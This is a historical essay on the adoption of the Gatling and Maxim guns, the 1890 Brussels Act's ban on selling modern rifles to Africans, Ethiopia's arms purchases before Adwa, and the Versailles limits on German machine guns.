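Governments were quick to buy their first Gatlings. The US Army adopted the gun in August 1866 and ordered 100. Russia took 400 in the early 1870s, Britain introduced it in 1874, and the Russians and Ottomans both had it when they went to war in 1877. Egypt, Morocco, China, Japan and most South American states also bought some. But most of these armies bought few and gave them only a minor role in their plans.

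Armies that supplied their troops by horse and wagon had reason to worry about how much ammunition early machine guns would use. In the Civil War, officers objected that the "coffee mill" gun, a single-barrelled rival of the Gatling that fired up to 120 shots a minute, would use too much to be practical. A British officer, Major Fosbery, calculated that nearly seven pounds of lead would pass through the gun's barrel every minute, and reported that drops of molten metal fell from the muzzle in a trial. The American general Benjamin Butler bought twelve Gatlings during the war, with 12,000 rounds, enough for each gun to fire for five minutes at 200 shots a minute.

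The guns also jammed, often because of the cartridges. Britain insisted on using its Boxer cartridge, which had a body of thin rolled brass attached to an iron base. In the first British trials, the Gatling's hook repeatedly tore off the base and left the brass stuck in the barrel. *Mass Production of Death* calls the Gatling extremely prone to jams, which seems inconsistent with the American test of 1873, when the cartridges were good. But soldiers judged the guns by how they performed in the field. Charles Callwell, who wrote the standard British manual on colonial warfare, listed four battles between 1879 and 1887 in which machine guns of various makes had jammed. Officers who had seen this happen had a practical reason to distrust anyone selling the guns, even if they were not snobs or reactionaries.

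Armies were also unsure who should use the weapon. Gatling's gun was heavy, so they put it on a cannon's carriage and gave it to artillerymen. American testers compared it with howitzers firing canister, a tin of small balls that spread out like shotgun pellets. Forgotten Weapons' *Book Review* of David Armstrong's *Bullets and Bureaucrats*, a history of the machine gun in the US Army, says that officers rated the early guns poorly in these comparisons and tended to send them to forts. The Gatling did better in the competitive trials described in the navy history, where it put more bullets into the target than cannon did. The verdicts may differ because the tests differed, but both compared the gun with artillery.

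George Custer's decision to leave his Gatling guns behind before the Battle of the Little Bighorn in 1876 is the best-known example of an officer ignoring the weapon. ibiblio claims that a single gun of the 90-pound model would have reversed the result. But other accounts describe heavier guns on carriages, pulled by worn-out cavalry horses. These would have slowed Custer, who was trying to move fast over broken country.

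Navies had fewer of these problems. A ship could carry a heavy gun and plenty of ammunition without needing horses to haul them, and from 1877 fast torpedo boats gave naval officers an obvious target. The Gatling's solid bullets could not stop such a boat. The American engineer Benjamin Hotchkiss, working in France, sold navies a hand-cranked gun with five barrels that fired 37 mm explosive shells.

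The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 helped Hotchkiss because it banned explosive shells lighter than 400 grams (ibiblio gives 450). The Royal Navy was testing a Swedish gun, but a version as light as the Hotchkiss could fire nothing larger than a one-inch projectile, which weighed much less than the limit and so could not legally be explosive. The treaty therefore affected which rapid-firing gun navies preferred, but it did not stop them from buying one.

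### Maxim's gun

Hiram Maxim removed the crank. Firing a rifle had left his shoulder black and blue, as ibiblio's *Maxim Machine Guns*, from the same navy history, relates, and he wondered whether the recoil could do something useful. By the spring of 1884 he had finished a gun that used it to reload. A cycle of the improved gun ran as follows:

1. The cartridge fires, and the recoil drives the barrel and bolt backwards together for about three-quarters of an inch.
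2. A curved surface bends the toggle, a hinged joint that works like a knee and has been holding the bolt shut. The bolt continues backwards without the barrel and stretches a spring.
3. The face of the bolt pulls the empty case out of the barrel and a new cartridge out of the ammunition belt. It then slides down so that the new cartridge lines up with the barrel.
4. The spring pulls the bolt forward and loads the cartridge. The toggle straightens and locks, and the gun fires again if the gunner is still pressing the trigger.

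The gun fired about 600 shots a minute from a single water-cooled barrel. Crews usually fired more slowly in battle. The First World War historian Paul Cornish puts rapid fire at about 250 shots a minute, in bursts of ten to fifty (*A thirty-year-old invention*, 1914-1918-online).

The one drawback of automatic loading was that a faulty cartridge produced no recoil, so the mechanism stopped until someone cleared it, according to *Maxim Machine Gun*. A man turning a Gatling's crank could often keep firing after a dud. In other ways the Maxim was a much better weapon for soldiers on foot. The gun itself weighed about 27 kilograms, and one man could fire it, although it usually took a crew to carry it with its mount, water and ammunition.

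Maxim promoted his gun energetically. He founded a company in November 1884 with money from Albert Vickers, of the British steel family, and by 1888 he had shown the gun to officers from Britain, France, Switzerland, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia. The Italians left a gun in the sea for three days, and it still fired without being cleaned. An Austrian archduke told Maxim that the gun fired "too fast" and was the most dreadful instrument he had ever seen.

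Britain asked for a gun under 100 pounds that could fire 1,000 rounds in four minutes. Maxim supplied three for trial in March 1887, and in the last firing one of them shot 1,000 rounds in a minute and a half. The government bought all three, and in October 1888 General Garnet Wolseley, who had seen an early demonstration, ordered 120 more. That order came about four and a half years after Maxim finished his first gun, which is fairly quick for a peacetime army buying an unfamiliar machine.

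Sales elsewhere were uneven. The Russian navy took 12 guns after Maxim's visit in 1887, lost interest for nearly a decade, then bought 179 in 1897. Switzerland acquired 72 between 1891 and 1894, mostly for fortresses and mountain troops. The US Army had been looking at the Maxim since 1887 but adopted it only in 1904.

Austria-Hungary accidentally obstructed its own purchase of the Maxim gun. Its officers wanted a gun that fired their service cartridge, but the law forbade anyone to take that cartridge out of the country. Maxim had to work from a drawing and an empty case, and his British supplier misread the continental measurements and put too little powder in the cartridges. Maxim compensated by weakening the gun's springs, and the official trial went ahead in July 1888.

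Maxim's company merged with its Swedish-owned rival Nordenfelt in 1888, helped by a £1.9 million share issue by the Rothschild bank, and Vickers bought the combined firm in 1897. Licences then allowed other countries to make Maxims themselves. The German firm DWM made them for Germany and for export, and sold 58 to the Russian army in 1899. Russia arranged in 1902 to make its own and started in 1905, but mass production took another five years. A machine-gun manual at Project Gutenberg, from shortly before the First World War, lists Maxims in eight armies, including those of Germany, Russia, Britain and Turkey. France and Japan used a later Hotchkiss, a true machine gun that reloaded with gas from the barrel. British law did not stop Vickers from helping to equip countries that would soon be fighting British soldiers.

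### Colonial battles

European armies first used Maxims heavily in Africa. On 25 October 1893 about 5,000 Ndebele (Matabele) warriors attacked a column of the British South Africa Company, a private company with a royal charter, near the Shangani River in what is now Zimbabwe. The column had about 700 men and five Maxims. It formed its wagons into a defensive ring and lost only a handful of men. Estimates of the Ndebele dead run as high as 1,500, but nobody made a careful count.

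The battle of Omdurman, on 2 September 1898, was much larger. General Herbert Kitchener had about 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, with 20 Maxims on land and 24 on gunboats. His army faced roughly 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan. Nearly 11,000 of the Khalifa's men died, compared with fewer than 50 of Kitchener's.

Such figures gave the Maxim a reputation for winning these battles by itself. In a satirical poem of 1898, the writer Hilaire Belloc had a character boast that "we have got / The Maxim gun, and they have not". No one recorded which weapon killed whom, but we can roughly compare the Maxim's firepower with that of riflemen. A rifleman of the 1890s could fire about ten aimed shots a minute, so a Maxim firing 250 a minute fired as many as 25 men. It was probably also more accurate. In a trial in Baden in 1869, a Gatling hit the target with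 88 per cent of its bullets at 800 metres, while 100 picked riflemen hit it with 27 per cent. If the Maxim had a similar advantage in accuracy, one gun might equal about 80 riflemen.

At Shangani, five Maxims would then have equalled about 400 riflemen in a column of 700, and supplied more than a third of its firepower. At Omdurman, 44 Maxims would have equalled about 3,500 riflemen, alongside about 20,000 actual riflemen and 80 artillery pieces. This calculation is crude, partly because much of Kitchener's infantry could not fire at any one moment. The Maxims' share of the firepower at Omdurman was therefore probably larger than these numbers suggest, but they are very unlikely to have done most of the killing there.

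Winston Churchill's account of Omdurman, where he fought as a young officer, gives some support for this. He described artillery opening fire at nearly 3,000 yards, well before the Maxims did. The attackers got no closer than about 800 yards to the British infantry, who had modern magazine rifles, but came within about 300 yards of Egyptian troops with older single-shot rifles. Maxims supported both parts of the line, so much of the difference probably came from the rifles.

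The machine gun therefore mattered most to small expeditions, which had few riflemen and no room for error. European generals could reasonably doubt how much they could learn from these battles about war at home. A European enemy would have artillery that could destroy a machine gun from beyond its range, as Prussian artillery had done in 1870, and would not usually charge in a mass across open ground.

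### Whether officers' beliefs held it back

John Ellis, in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), argues that the deeper obstacle in Britain was social. Most British officers came from landed families or shared their outlook. They believed that courage, discipline and the charge decided battles, and a machine that let a few gunners cut down brave men threatened that belief. In Ellis's account, they accepted the gun for killing Africans but could not imagine it dominating a war between Europeans.

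The U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942) reports that many soldiers in the later nineteenth century thought it wrong to use machine guns against "civilized troops". It compares them with James Puckle, the early eighteenth-century English inventor who designed a crank-turned gun to shoot round bullets at Christians and square ones at Turks. But governments hardly acted on this scruple. France used the mitrailleuse against Prussians in 1870, and nobody at The Hague in 1899 proposed banning the use of machine guns between Europeans.

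Armstrong's explanation for the United States relies less on class. According to the Forgotten Weapons review, the two main obstacles were small peacetime budgets and little interest in finding out what the guns were good for. Congress would not pay for experiments, and without experiments no branch of the army could show that it needed the gun. In 1898 Captain John Parker broke this deadlock largely on his own. His immediate superior opposed his plan to take Gatlings to Cuba, so he went to a more senior general, and four guns under his command supported the American attack at Santiago. The army, which had owned Gatlings for 32 years, then asked him to work out how infantry regiments should organise machine guns.

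Later historians think that Ellis and others exaggerated the generals' stubbornness. Stephen Badsey's work shows that the British cavalry took up machine guns in the 1890s, when even traditional horsemen could see the value of a gun that kept up with them. The twelfth Earl of Dundonald, a cavalryman and grandson of the admiral who proposed sulphur smoke as a weapon, designed a light galloping carriage for the Maxim. The British commander-in-chief, the Duke of Cambridge, opposed many reforms but was delighted by Maxim's first gun.

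A comparison between countries also weakens Ellis's argument. Cornish describes the German army as late to adopt the machine gun, and finds that all the main armies issued it on a similar scale by 1914. France was a republic with many middle-class officers, while Prussian noblemen still held a large share of the senior posts in Germany. If class had been the main obstacle, these armies should have had quite different numbers of machine guns. Ellis could answer that officers all over Europe admired the charge, whatever their class. That is partly true, but it would mean that the gentry background of British officers explains very little about the gun's slow adoption.

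In 1909 instructors at the British army's School of Musketry, who understood the machine gun's value, asked for six per battalion instead of two. The government refused because of the cost, and the instructors trained infantrymen to fire at least fifteen aimed rifle shots a minute.

### Manchuria and 1914

The war between Russia and Japan in Manchuria in 1904–1905 was the first between modern armies in which machine guns played a large part on both sides. Russia began with few Maxims and urgently ordered 450 more, most of which reached the front before the war ended. Japan used Hotchkiss guns and bought more during the war. At Mukden, the last great land battle, Japan is usually said to have had about 200 machine guns and Russia 56.

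Foreign officers who observed the Russo-Japanese War learned from the Russian defense of Port Arthur that machine guns behind earthworks could stop infantry. But the Japanese infantry kept attacking and eventually took the position, with terrible losses, and Japan won the war. Officers who already believed in the attack and officers who wanted more machine guns could both find evidence for their views in Manchuria. Many drew both conclusions and wanted machine guns to help the infantry advance.

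Armies bought more machine guns afterwards. Germany began giving each infantry regiment a company of six machine guns in about 1908, and Russia began mass production in 1910. By 1914, British, French, German and Russian infantry battalions of roughly 1,000 men were normally allotted two each. A British, French or German division of twelve battalions therefore had 24, and a Russian division of sixteen had 32. Figures for whole armies are less certain, but common estimates are about 4,900 for Germany and 4,100 for Russia. Britain's much smaller army had far fewer.

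Germany did not start the First World War with several times as many machine guns as its enemies, although many accounts claim it did. Cornish traces this myth to German tactics. Britain gave its guns to individual battalions, usually in pairs, whereas a German regiment kept its six guns together and could concentrate them where they would do the most damage. British soldiers who faced six guns at once assumed that the Germans had more.

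Even in 1914, armies had only begun to adopt the machine gun. The Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front on the Marne that year, and 31.5 in the same area in 1918. By then, a long war on a fixed front had settled the arguments about ammunition, cost and purpose that had lasted since the 1860s.

### How much of the delay was deliberate

Attempts to keep the machine gun from rivals caused very little of the delay. The American export ban of the 1860s lasted a few years at most, and the Austrian rule on cartridges inconvenienced a government that wanted the gun. French secrecy did not stop Prussia from noticing the mitrailleuse, and Prussia could have bought Gatlings openly if it had wanted a similar weapon.

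Ministers refused to pay for more guns, and generals sent the ones they had to forts. These deliberate choices delayed the weapon's spread, but they were not relinquishment, because no government gave up machine guns to make war less deadly or in exchange for a promise from a rival. Cost probably kept the War Office from accepting six guns per battalion in 1909.

Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity fits this history reasonably well. The guns were cheap compared with a warship or an artillery park, but an army had to decide who would carry them, where to place them and how to keep them supplied. The timing is also consistent with the theory, since purchases grew after smokeless cartridges appeared in the late 1880s and again after the war in Manchuria, and neither increase came just after an embargo ended or a secret got out.

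That open market was for recognised governments, however. In the same years, the colonial powers were using the law to keep modern firearms from Africans.

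## The ban on modern rifles in Africa, 1888 to 1914

In 1890 seventeen governments agreed to keep modern rifles out of most of Africa. Under their treaty, the Brussels Conference Act, most of the states that made such rifles promised not to sell them to Africans, but kept the right to arm their own colonial troops. The ban was on a far larger scale than the papal embargo, and it lasted until the First World War. Its best-known failure was Ethiopia, which kept buying rifles and defeated an Italian army in 1896.

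### Europe's discarded guns

European armies changed their infantry rifles twice in about twenty-five years. In the 1860s they began replacing muzzle-loaders with breech-loaders, and in the 1880s they moved to magazine rifles, which hold several cartridges. Each change left governments with huge stocks of usable old guns, which dealers bought cheaply and sold abroad. Old Africa's *Arms Trade in East Africa*, a popular magazine article, lists British Martini-Henrys, German Mausers and French Gras rifles among the breech-loaders that reached Zanzibar in this way.

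Zanzibar, an island sultanate, was the main port for East Africa. Caravans carried its imports inland and returned with ivory and enslaved people. Pawełczak (2025), in *Firearms in the East African Hinterland*, gives these import figures, mostly from British consular reports:

| Year | Guns imported into Zanzibar |
|---|---|
| 1859–1860 | 22,780 |
| 1867–1868 | 12,937 |
| 1873–1874 | 13,000 |
| 1876–1877 | About 80,000 |
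| 1877–1878 | About 141,000 |
| 1878–1879 | About 133,000 |
| 1888 | 80,000 to 100,000 |

Pawełczak estimated the figures for the late 1870s by dividing the total value of the guns by an assumed price of two Maria Theresa thalers, the silver coins that merchants used in the region. If the average price was four thalers, about what a decent musket had cost in the 1840s, imports were only half as large. The figure for 1888 is also doubtful, because the same table values the guns imported in the first six months of that year at only about 35,000 thalers. Imports certainly rose steeply, but nobody knows how high they went.

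Figures for other ports are scarcer. In the mid-1860s the chairman of the Birmingham Small Arms Company thought his city alone sent 100,000 to 150,000 guns a year to West Africa, most of them cheap flintlocks.

Old muzzle-loaders still made up most of the trade in the 1880s, and some reportedly fell apart after four or five shots. But a used Winchester repeating rifle cost as little as 2 to 2.5 thalers on the coast, less than a musket had cost forty years earlier. This worried colonial officials. Cooper, in *Arms Trade Treaties and the Lessons of History*, quotes one who feared having to take over the continent when most of its people already carried "first-class breech-loading rifles".

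The sultans of Zanzibar had faced a similar problem and tried to stop gunpowder from reaching non-Muslims inland. Controlling powder made sense because it gets used up, whereas a musket can last for decades. The sultans had customs posts along the coast, and Pawełczak thinks they partly succeeded. Most of the Mijikenda peoples, who lived close to the port of Mombasa, still fought only with bows at the end of the pre-colonial period. But the sultans' own governors handed out guns and powder whenever they needed allies against a rebellion.

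Arab merchants inland were just as inconsistent. In the late 1850s the traveller Richard Burton thought them too wise to arm the peoples around them, and even the most powerful chiefs in Unyamwezi, in what is now western Tanzania, rarely received more than three old guns. Less than twenty years later, another traveller estimated that at least half the men in most villages there would carry a musket into battle. The profits help explain the change. In the 1880s Arab merchants sold the ruler Mirambo two Winchesters for about 80 kilograms of ivory, worth some forty times what the rifles cost on the coast.

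### The blockade of 1888–1889

In August 1888 the German East Africa Company, a private company chartered by the German government, took over the administration of the coast of present-day Tanzania under a lease from the sultan. The coastal people rose against the company within weeks and drove it out of almost every town. The men of one leader, Bwana Heri, used mainly breech-loaders. When the Germans captured the camp of another leader, Abushiri, they found mostly older guns.

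In December Britain and Germany, with the cooperation of Italy and Portugal, began a naval blockade of the coast to stop the export of enslaved people and the import of weapons. Ships could do little about the guns already on land, and Old Africa reports that the blockade never had much effect. Germany defeated the uprising by sending an army.

Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, traces the Brussels Act to this episode. In his account, the German government drafted a scheme of international control while trying to balance its commercial and security interests, and the conference later adopted much of it. Hamburg merchants sold guns at Zanzibar, and one firm's agent reported in 1875 that its muskets had killed 30 of their users in the port of Kilwa. A ban by Germany alone would have handed this trade to foreigners, whereas an international ban would hurt every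 country's merchants equally and make the new colony easier to hold.

Public anger about slavery helped make such a ban possible. In 1888 Charles Lavigerie, the Catholic archbishop of Algiers, toured European capitals describing slave raids in central Africa, and anti-slavery societies spread quickly. The campaign also helped Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, win Catholic votes in parliament for his East African expedition. The Brussels conference opened in November 1889 and produced the Act on 2 July 1890.

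### The arms articles

The ban covered a zone from latitude 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south, and from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, including islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore. It left out the Mediterranean coast and Egypt. The southern limit ran just north of the Transvaal, a republic of the Boers, white settlers of mainly Dutch descent. The Transvaal therefore did not break the Act when it bought some 37,000 Mauser rifles after 1895, which its soldiers used against Britain in 1899.

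Inside the zone, an imported gun had to pass through several stages. The English texts in The London Gazette of May 1892 and British Library's *File 5/6 I Brussels Conference and general rules and procedure on slave traffic* describe them:

1. The importer put the gun in a government warehouse at his own cost and risk.
2. He needed official permission to take it out. Officials normally had to refuse this for "arms of precision", such as rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders, and for their ammunition.
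3. Officials could release flintlocks with smooth barrels and ordinary "trade powder" for sale. They chose the regions where merchants could sell them and had to exclude any region with an active slave trade.
4. Every six months the merchant reported where his guns and powder had gone and how much remained in store.

Governments could still arm their own forces and license modern guns for travellers and for people who gave good guarantees that they would not pass the guns on. Officials stamped each licensed gun and issued a licence with the owner's name and the same mark. The licence lasted five years, and officials could renew it or withdraw it for abuse.

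The articles do not mention machine guns but almost certainly covered them. The general prohibition applied to all firearms, and the list of precision arms only gave examples. A Maxim gun has a rifled barrel and loads from the rear, so it could not have been allowed in as a flintlock. Colonial armies could import Maxims without limit. The Act also let governments delegate their anti-slavery duties to chartered companies, such as the one that used five Maxims against the Ndebele in 1893.

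The exception for flintlocks made the Act easier for the signatories to accept. Gunmakers in Liège, Belgium, still made these muskets largely for African buyers, and colonial ports collected duty on them. Officials also thought flintlocks were fairly harmless, but in some places they were wrong. British naval officers on the Congo estuary had warned in the 1860s that hidden men with muskets could do serious damage at short range. Flintlocks also suited people who might lose their foreign suppliers, because they needed no percussion caps or metal cartridges, could often be mended by a local smith, and could be loaded with nails.

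### Anti-slavery and conquest

The Act's case against guns had some basis in fact. Slave traders in East Africa paid for captives with muskets, which the sellers used to take more captives. The Zigua, who lived near the northern coast of what is now Tanzania, became much stronger through this trade. A government that sincerely wanted to end slave raids had good reason to restrict firearms.

But the Act treated European rule as the main way to end slavery. Article 1 of the official text, *General Act—Slave Trade* in the U.S. Statutes at Large, lists seven means of fighting the slave trade. The first six include colonial administration, fortified stations, railways, steamboats with fortified posts on the banks, and "flying columns" (mobile military forces). The seventh is the restriction of firearms, "at least of those of modern pattern". A colonial officer who built a fort in an independent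 chief's territory could claim to be carrying out an anti-slavery treaty, and the chief could not legally buy a rifle to resist him.

*Zoning Control* (2022), an article on the Act's legal legacy, argues that the Act supplied a justification for the division of Africa that European governments had worked out at Berlin in 1884–1885. The list of delegates supports this reading, since no independent ruler from inside the zone signed for himself. Sir John Kirk and William Göhring, the delegates of Britain and Germany, also signed for the sultan of Zanzibar. The Congo's sovereign was King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled it from Brussels.

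The choice of which weapons to ban fits the aim of conquest better than that of abolition. Slave raiders had mostly used muskets, which the Act still let merchants sell in some regions. Breech-loaders were much more dangerous than muskets to a European column. The rule against selling muskets in slave-trading regions partly answers this objection, but merchants could carry them inland from regions where the sale was legal.

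### Where the ban worked and where it leaked

The Act took effect in April 1892. It probably reduced imports most at Zanzibar, where the sultan had forbidden unlicensed imports in 1889 under British pressure and Britain had declared a protectorate in 1890. No good series of figures exists for the following years. Old Africa estimates that more than a million guns reached East Africa between 1885 and 1902. If imports ran at 80,000 to 100,000 a year until the end of 1891, some 300,000 to 440,000 would remain for the next eleven years, or about 27,000 to 40,000 a year, at most half the earlier rate. Both starting figures are rough, though, and the estimate of a million may leave out many smuggled guns.

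In German East Africa, the colony whose troubles had led to the Act, significant quantities of arms and powder reached the interior after a short period of official limits, according to Pawełczak. When the Maji Maji uprising began in the colony in 1905, Matumbi rebels, who lived near the coast, had many guns. One commander reportedly led 2,000 gunmen, though that number may be too high. The Ngindo, who had less experience with muskets, still used bows and poisoned arrows.

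Some rulers in West Africa bought modern weapons before controls tightened. Between January 1891 and August 1892 the kingdom of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, bought about 1,700 quick-loading rifles and five machine guns from German merchants. France conquered Dahomey soon afterwards. Samori Touré, who built a large state in the upper Niger region and fought the French until 1898, bought rifles through British Sierra Leone. He found this much harder in the 1890s, partly because of British restrictions and partly because French troops cut the roads to the coast.

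Samori responded by having his smiths copy modern rifles by hand, which was exceptional. East African smiths could repair guns, and by the 1880s each of the larger Zigua villages had one who could make parts for a simple gun. But a breech-loader also needed metal cartridges that fitted it exactly, and few African workshops could make enough of them for a war. A ruler with many modern rifles could therefore still be unable to fight for long. People with muskets depended less on imports, although most still needed to buy powder.

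A few officials enforced the ban brutally. Charles Stokes, a former missionary, had taken 100 breech-loaders and 20,000 rounds of ammunition to Uganda, according to Old Africa. In January 1895 an officer of Leopold's Congo state accused him of selling guns to its Arab enemies and hanged him after a hasty trial. Britain and Germany protested, and the Congo state had to pay compensation.

Smuggling was heaviest around the Gulf of Aden. Traders moved their business to Muscat, in Arabia, and to Djibouti, the port of French Somaliland. They carried guns to the Somali coast in dhows, the region's sailing boats. A dhow's crew could see a warship's smoke from far away, hide close to the shore and land the guns after dark. If a patrol came too near, the crew could drop the guns in shallow water and perhaps come back for them. Some of these guns went inland to Lake Rudolf, now Lake Turkana, and on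 to Uganda.

Muscat was outside the zone, and an old treaty gave French merchants the right to trade there. Many dhows also flew the French flag, which made it harder for the Royal Navy to search them. *The Arms Trade in East Africa in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Beachey, 1962) cites British, French and Italian diplomatic papers from 1901 and 1902 on this traffic, so the three signatories were still arguing about it a decade after the Act took effect. Britain did not get an effective arms warehouse at Muscat until 1912.

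### Ethiopia

Ethiopia lay entirely inside the zone but was not an original signatory. Its position under the Act depended on a dispute over its independence. In May 1889 Menelik II, who had just claimed the imperial throne, signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Amharic version said he could use the Italian government in his dealings with other powers, while the Italian version obliged him to. Italy therefore announced that Ethiopia was its protectorate, and in 1890 it also declared Ethiopia's adherence to the Brussels Act.

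This gave Menelik a legal argument for buying weapons. Under the Act's transit rule, a state that held the coast generally could not refuse passage to arms for an inland signatory or "adherent Power" without its own access to the sea. The inland government only had to certify that the arms were not for sale and were for its own authorities or certain other approved users. If Ethiopia had joined as an independent state, Menelik could certify his own orders and France could send them through its Somali ports. But if Ethiopia was an Italian protectorate, Italy had to issue the certificate, and France had no duty to let the weapons through because Italy had its own port at Massawa.

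France did not accept the Italian claim and let the trade continue. It wanted Ethiopian commerce for its new port, and a strong Ethiopia would limit Italian and British expansion. Russia, which saw the Ethiopians as fellow Orthodox Christians and possible allies, sent weapons and advisers.

Italy had been one of Menelik's most useful suppliers. It had given him rifles in the 1880s, hoping he would weaken the previous emperor, and the Treaty of Wuchale let him import arms through Massawa. An Italian loan of 1889 paid for more. In early 1893, around the time he received some two million Italian cartridges, Menelik renounced the treaty. By 1896 Ethiopia is commonly thought to have had about 100,000 modern rifles, though nobody counted them. They were a mix of French, Italian, Russian, British and American types, which must have made ammunition hard to supply.

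In 1895 Italy invaded Ethiopia from Eritrea, its colony on the Red Sea. On the night of 29 February 1896 General Oreste Baratieri marched about 17,000 men towards Menelik's camp near Adwa. His columns lost touch with each other in the mountains, partly because their maps were bad. Menelik had modern artillery and perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with firearms. In the morning they defeated the Italian brigades one after another. Around 6,000 or 7,000 soldiers died on the Italian side, including many Eritreans, and Baratieri lost all his artillery. Probably at least 4,000 Ethiopians died. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's full independence.

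At Adwa, an army of mostly spearmen would have had little chance against modern rifles and artillery. Pawełczak describes the historian Richard Reid's view that firearms remained secondary in nineteenth-century Ethiopian warfare because they replaced spears very slowly, which may be right for earlier decades but does not fit this battle. Menelik's rifles do not fully explain his victory, however. He also outnumbered the Italians by about six to one, and he had the taxes, officials and alliances with regional lords to assemble such an army and feed it for months. Few other African rulers could have done this even with free access to the same rifles.

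The arms trade grew after Adwa, and some of the guns passed through Ethiopia to neighbouring colonies. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy signed a separate agreement to supervise shipments to Ethiopia, which suggests that the original Act had not worked there.

### Did the Act make a difference?

People have had reason to call the Act a dead letter. Smugglers landed guns for decades, German East Africa let many through, and the largest African buyer got most of its modern weapons from the Act's signatories. Old Africa concludes that the trade began to shrink only when Britain firmly established its rule.

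Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, argues that governments implemented the Act much more widely than historians have recognised. He also sees it as part of a larger system of colonial gun laws, which sorted people into grades and specified which kinds of weapon each grade could own, trade or use. On this view, some smuggling does not show that the system failed, because a colonial government could tolerate thousands of old muskets as long as its own soldiers had magazine rifles and most of their possible opponents did not.

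Cooper is probably right that calling the ban a dead letter sets too high a standard. Colonial governments needed to keep modern rifles out only until they had occupied the interior, which in much of the zone took another ten or fifteen years. After that, their own police could search villages, register guns and confiscate them. In *Merchandise of Power*, a description of his research on the arms trade, Brahm treats such controls as an important part of building colonial rule in East Africa, but notes that people undermined them openly and in secret.

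But the Act was only one cause of the inequality in arms. Many societies were small, poor or divided, and would have struggled to buy and supply thousands of breech-loaders even in an open market. Nor did modern rifles guarantee success. In 1888 agents of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes promised the Ndebele king, Lobengula, 1,000 Martini-Henrys and 100,000 cartridges in return for mining rights. Five years later Rhodes's company defeated Lobengula's army, which had many of these rifles but little training in their use.

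Comparing Ethiopia with its neighbours exaggerates the effect of the ban, because Ethiopia was larger and better organised than most of them, and those advantages helped it get arms as well as use them. The Act probably made the greatest difference to rulers such as Samori, who had a strong army and money to spend but were losing access to the coast. Even in his case, the French advance would have cut off much of the supply without any treaty.

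### A suppliers' cartel

The signatories behaved much like a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to restrict what they sell. They had a good chance of success because African workshops could not make modern cartridges in large numbers, and the members included the United States and almost every major arms producer in Europe. The members also shared a fear that their colonial subjects would rebel. But any member could profit by supplying what the others withheld, and they had no joint inspectors and no way to punish a government that cheated. The Act required each government only to share information and to propose penalties for offenders under its own laws.

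The agreement held best when no member wanted the buyer to have guns. It broke down over Ethiopia because France and Russia saw an advantage in arming Italy's opponent, and because Italy had earlier armed Ethiopia itself, thinking it was a client state. The German merchants who sold rifles to Dahomey had a simpler motive, since they profited from sales of weapons that would be used against the French.

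Europe's arms race also worked against the cartel. Every time armies adopted a better rifle, they created another surplus of old ones, and a gun that was nearly worthless to a European army could still fetch a high price in ivory. Governments sold the old rifles instead of destroying them, which helped to pay for the new ones.

The ban deprived Africans of a means of resisting conquest, while the governments that denied them rifles brought in magazine rifles and Maxims for their own troops. It also did little for people who already faced well-armed neighbours, because it left existing guns where they were. Before 1890, several East African societies that could not get guns or powder had copied the spears and tactics of the Ngoni, a people of southern African origin who raided them. This could work against other Africans with poor muskets, but was far less effective against German machine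 guns. In the Maji Maji war, many rebels trusted specially prepared water to protect them from bullets. The war killed 15 Europeans and between 75,000 and 300,000 Africans, most of whom died of hunger after German troops destroyed their crops and food stores.

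## Limits on machine guns after 1918: Germany, the arms trade and American civilians

The Brussels Act had relied on buyers being unable to make modern rifles themselves. After the First World War, nobody could hope to restrict machine guns in the same way, because factories in all the main industrial countries had built them and huge numbers of soldiers had learned to use them. Governments still tried to limit who could have them. The Allies restricted Germany's machine guns from 1920, diplomats drafted two conventions on the international arms trade, and the United States began to tax and register its citizens' machine guns in 1934.

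### The allowance for Germany

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men. It also limited the army to 792 heavy and 1,134 light machine guns, with 8,000 rounds for each, according to the table *Maximum stocks authorised* in the US State Department's annotated edition of the treaty. The Allies later raised these limits to 861 heavy and 1,475 light guns.

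The army the treaty allowed Germany could still be well armed for its size. It was originally allowed about 19 machine guns per thousand men, compared with two in a typical infantry battalion of 1914. The Allies wanted a small army that could keep order and guard the frontiers, and did not expect it to do without machine guns, which were a standard weapon.

Germany had to give up nearly all the machine guns it had left from the war. In a speech on 16 March 1935, Adolf Hitler claimed that it had handed over 130,558 machine guns and 243,937 spare barrels, according to the US State Department's *Armament, munitions and material*. Hitler was repudiating the limits that day and wanted to show that Germany had met its obligations, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Even if the true number was half that, the treaty let Germany keep only about 3 per cent as many machine guns as it surrendered.

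The treaty also restricted the arms industry. Germany could make weapons only in factories that the Allies had approved, and had to close every other establishment that made, stored or designed them. It could not import arms or make them for export. Without exports, a gunmaker would have only one small army to supply and would struggle to keep its engineers employed.

A commission of Allied officers supervised the destruction. Allied troops in the Rhineland backed the commission, and in January 1925 the Allies refused to leave the area around Cologne on schedule because Germany had not fully disarmed. But the inspectors usually travelled with German liaison officers, which made surprise visits difficult. The inspectors left Germany in January 1927.

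Germany was slow to meet some of the terms. It was supposed to cut its army to 100,000 men by March 1920, but the Allies extended the deadline to January 1921. They also let it expand its uniformed police to 150,000 men. The US State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army* notes that in March 1931 Allied ambassadors were still dissatisfied with the army's organisation and the police.

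### Hidden guns and a Swiss factory

The German army hid thousands of machine guns from Allied inspectors, in secret depots and with paramilitary groups. It also moved some forbidden work abroad. From the mid-1920s German pilots, and later tank crews, trained in the Soviet Union, where the Allies had no right to inspect. The arms firm Krupp worked through the Swedish company Bofors.

In Germany, the army had old water-cooled guns rebuilt as a lighter, air-cooled model called the MG 13. Historians usually explain the "13" as an attempt to pass the gun off as a design from before the First World War.

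The more important design work went through Switzerland. In 1929 the German firm Rheinmetall took control of a factory at Solothurn, which could develop and sell weapons that Rheinmetall could not legally export from Germany. Austria and Hungary adopted the factory's light machine gun, the MG 30. The German army did not, but Mauser engineers reworked it into the MG 34, which German troops began to receive in the mid-1930s.

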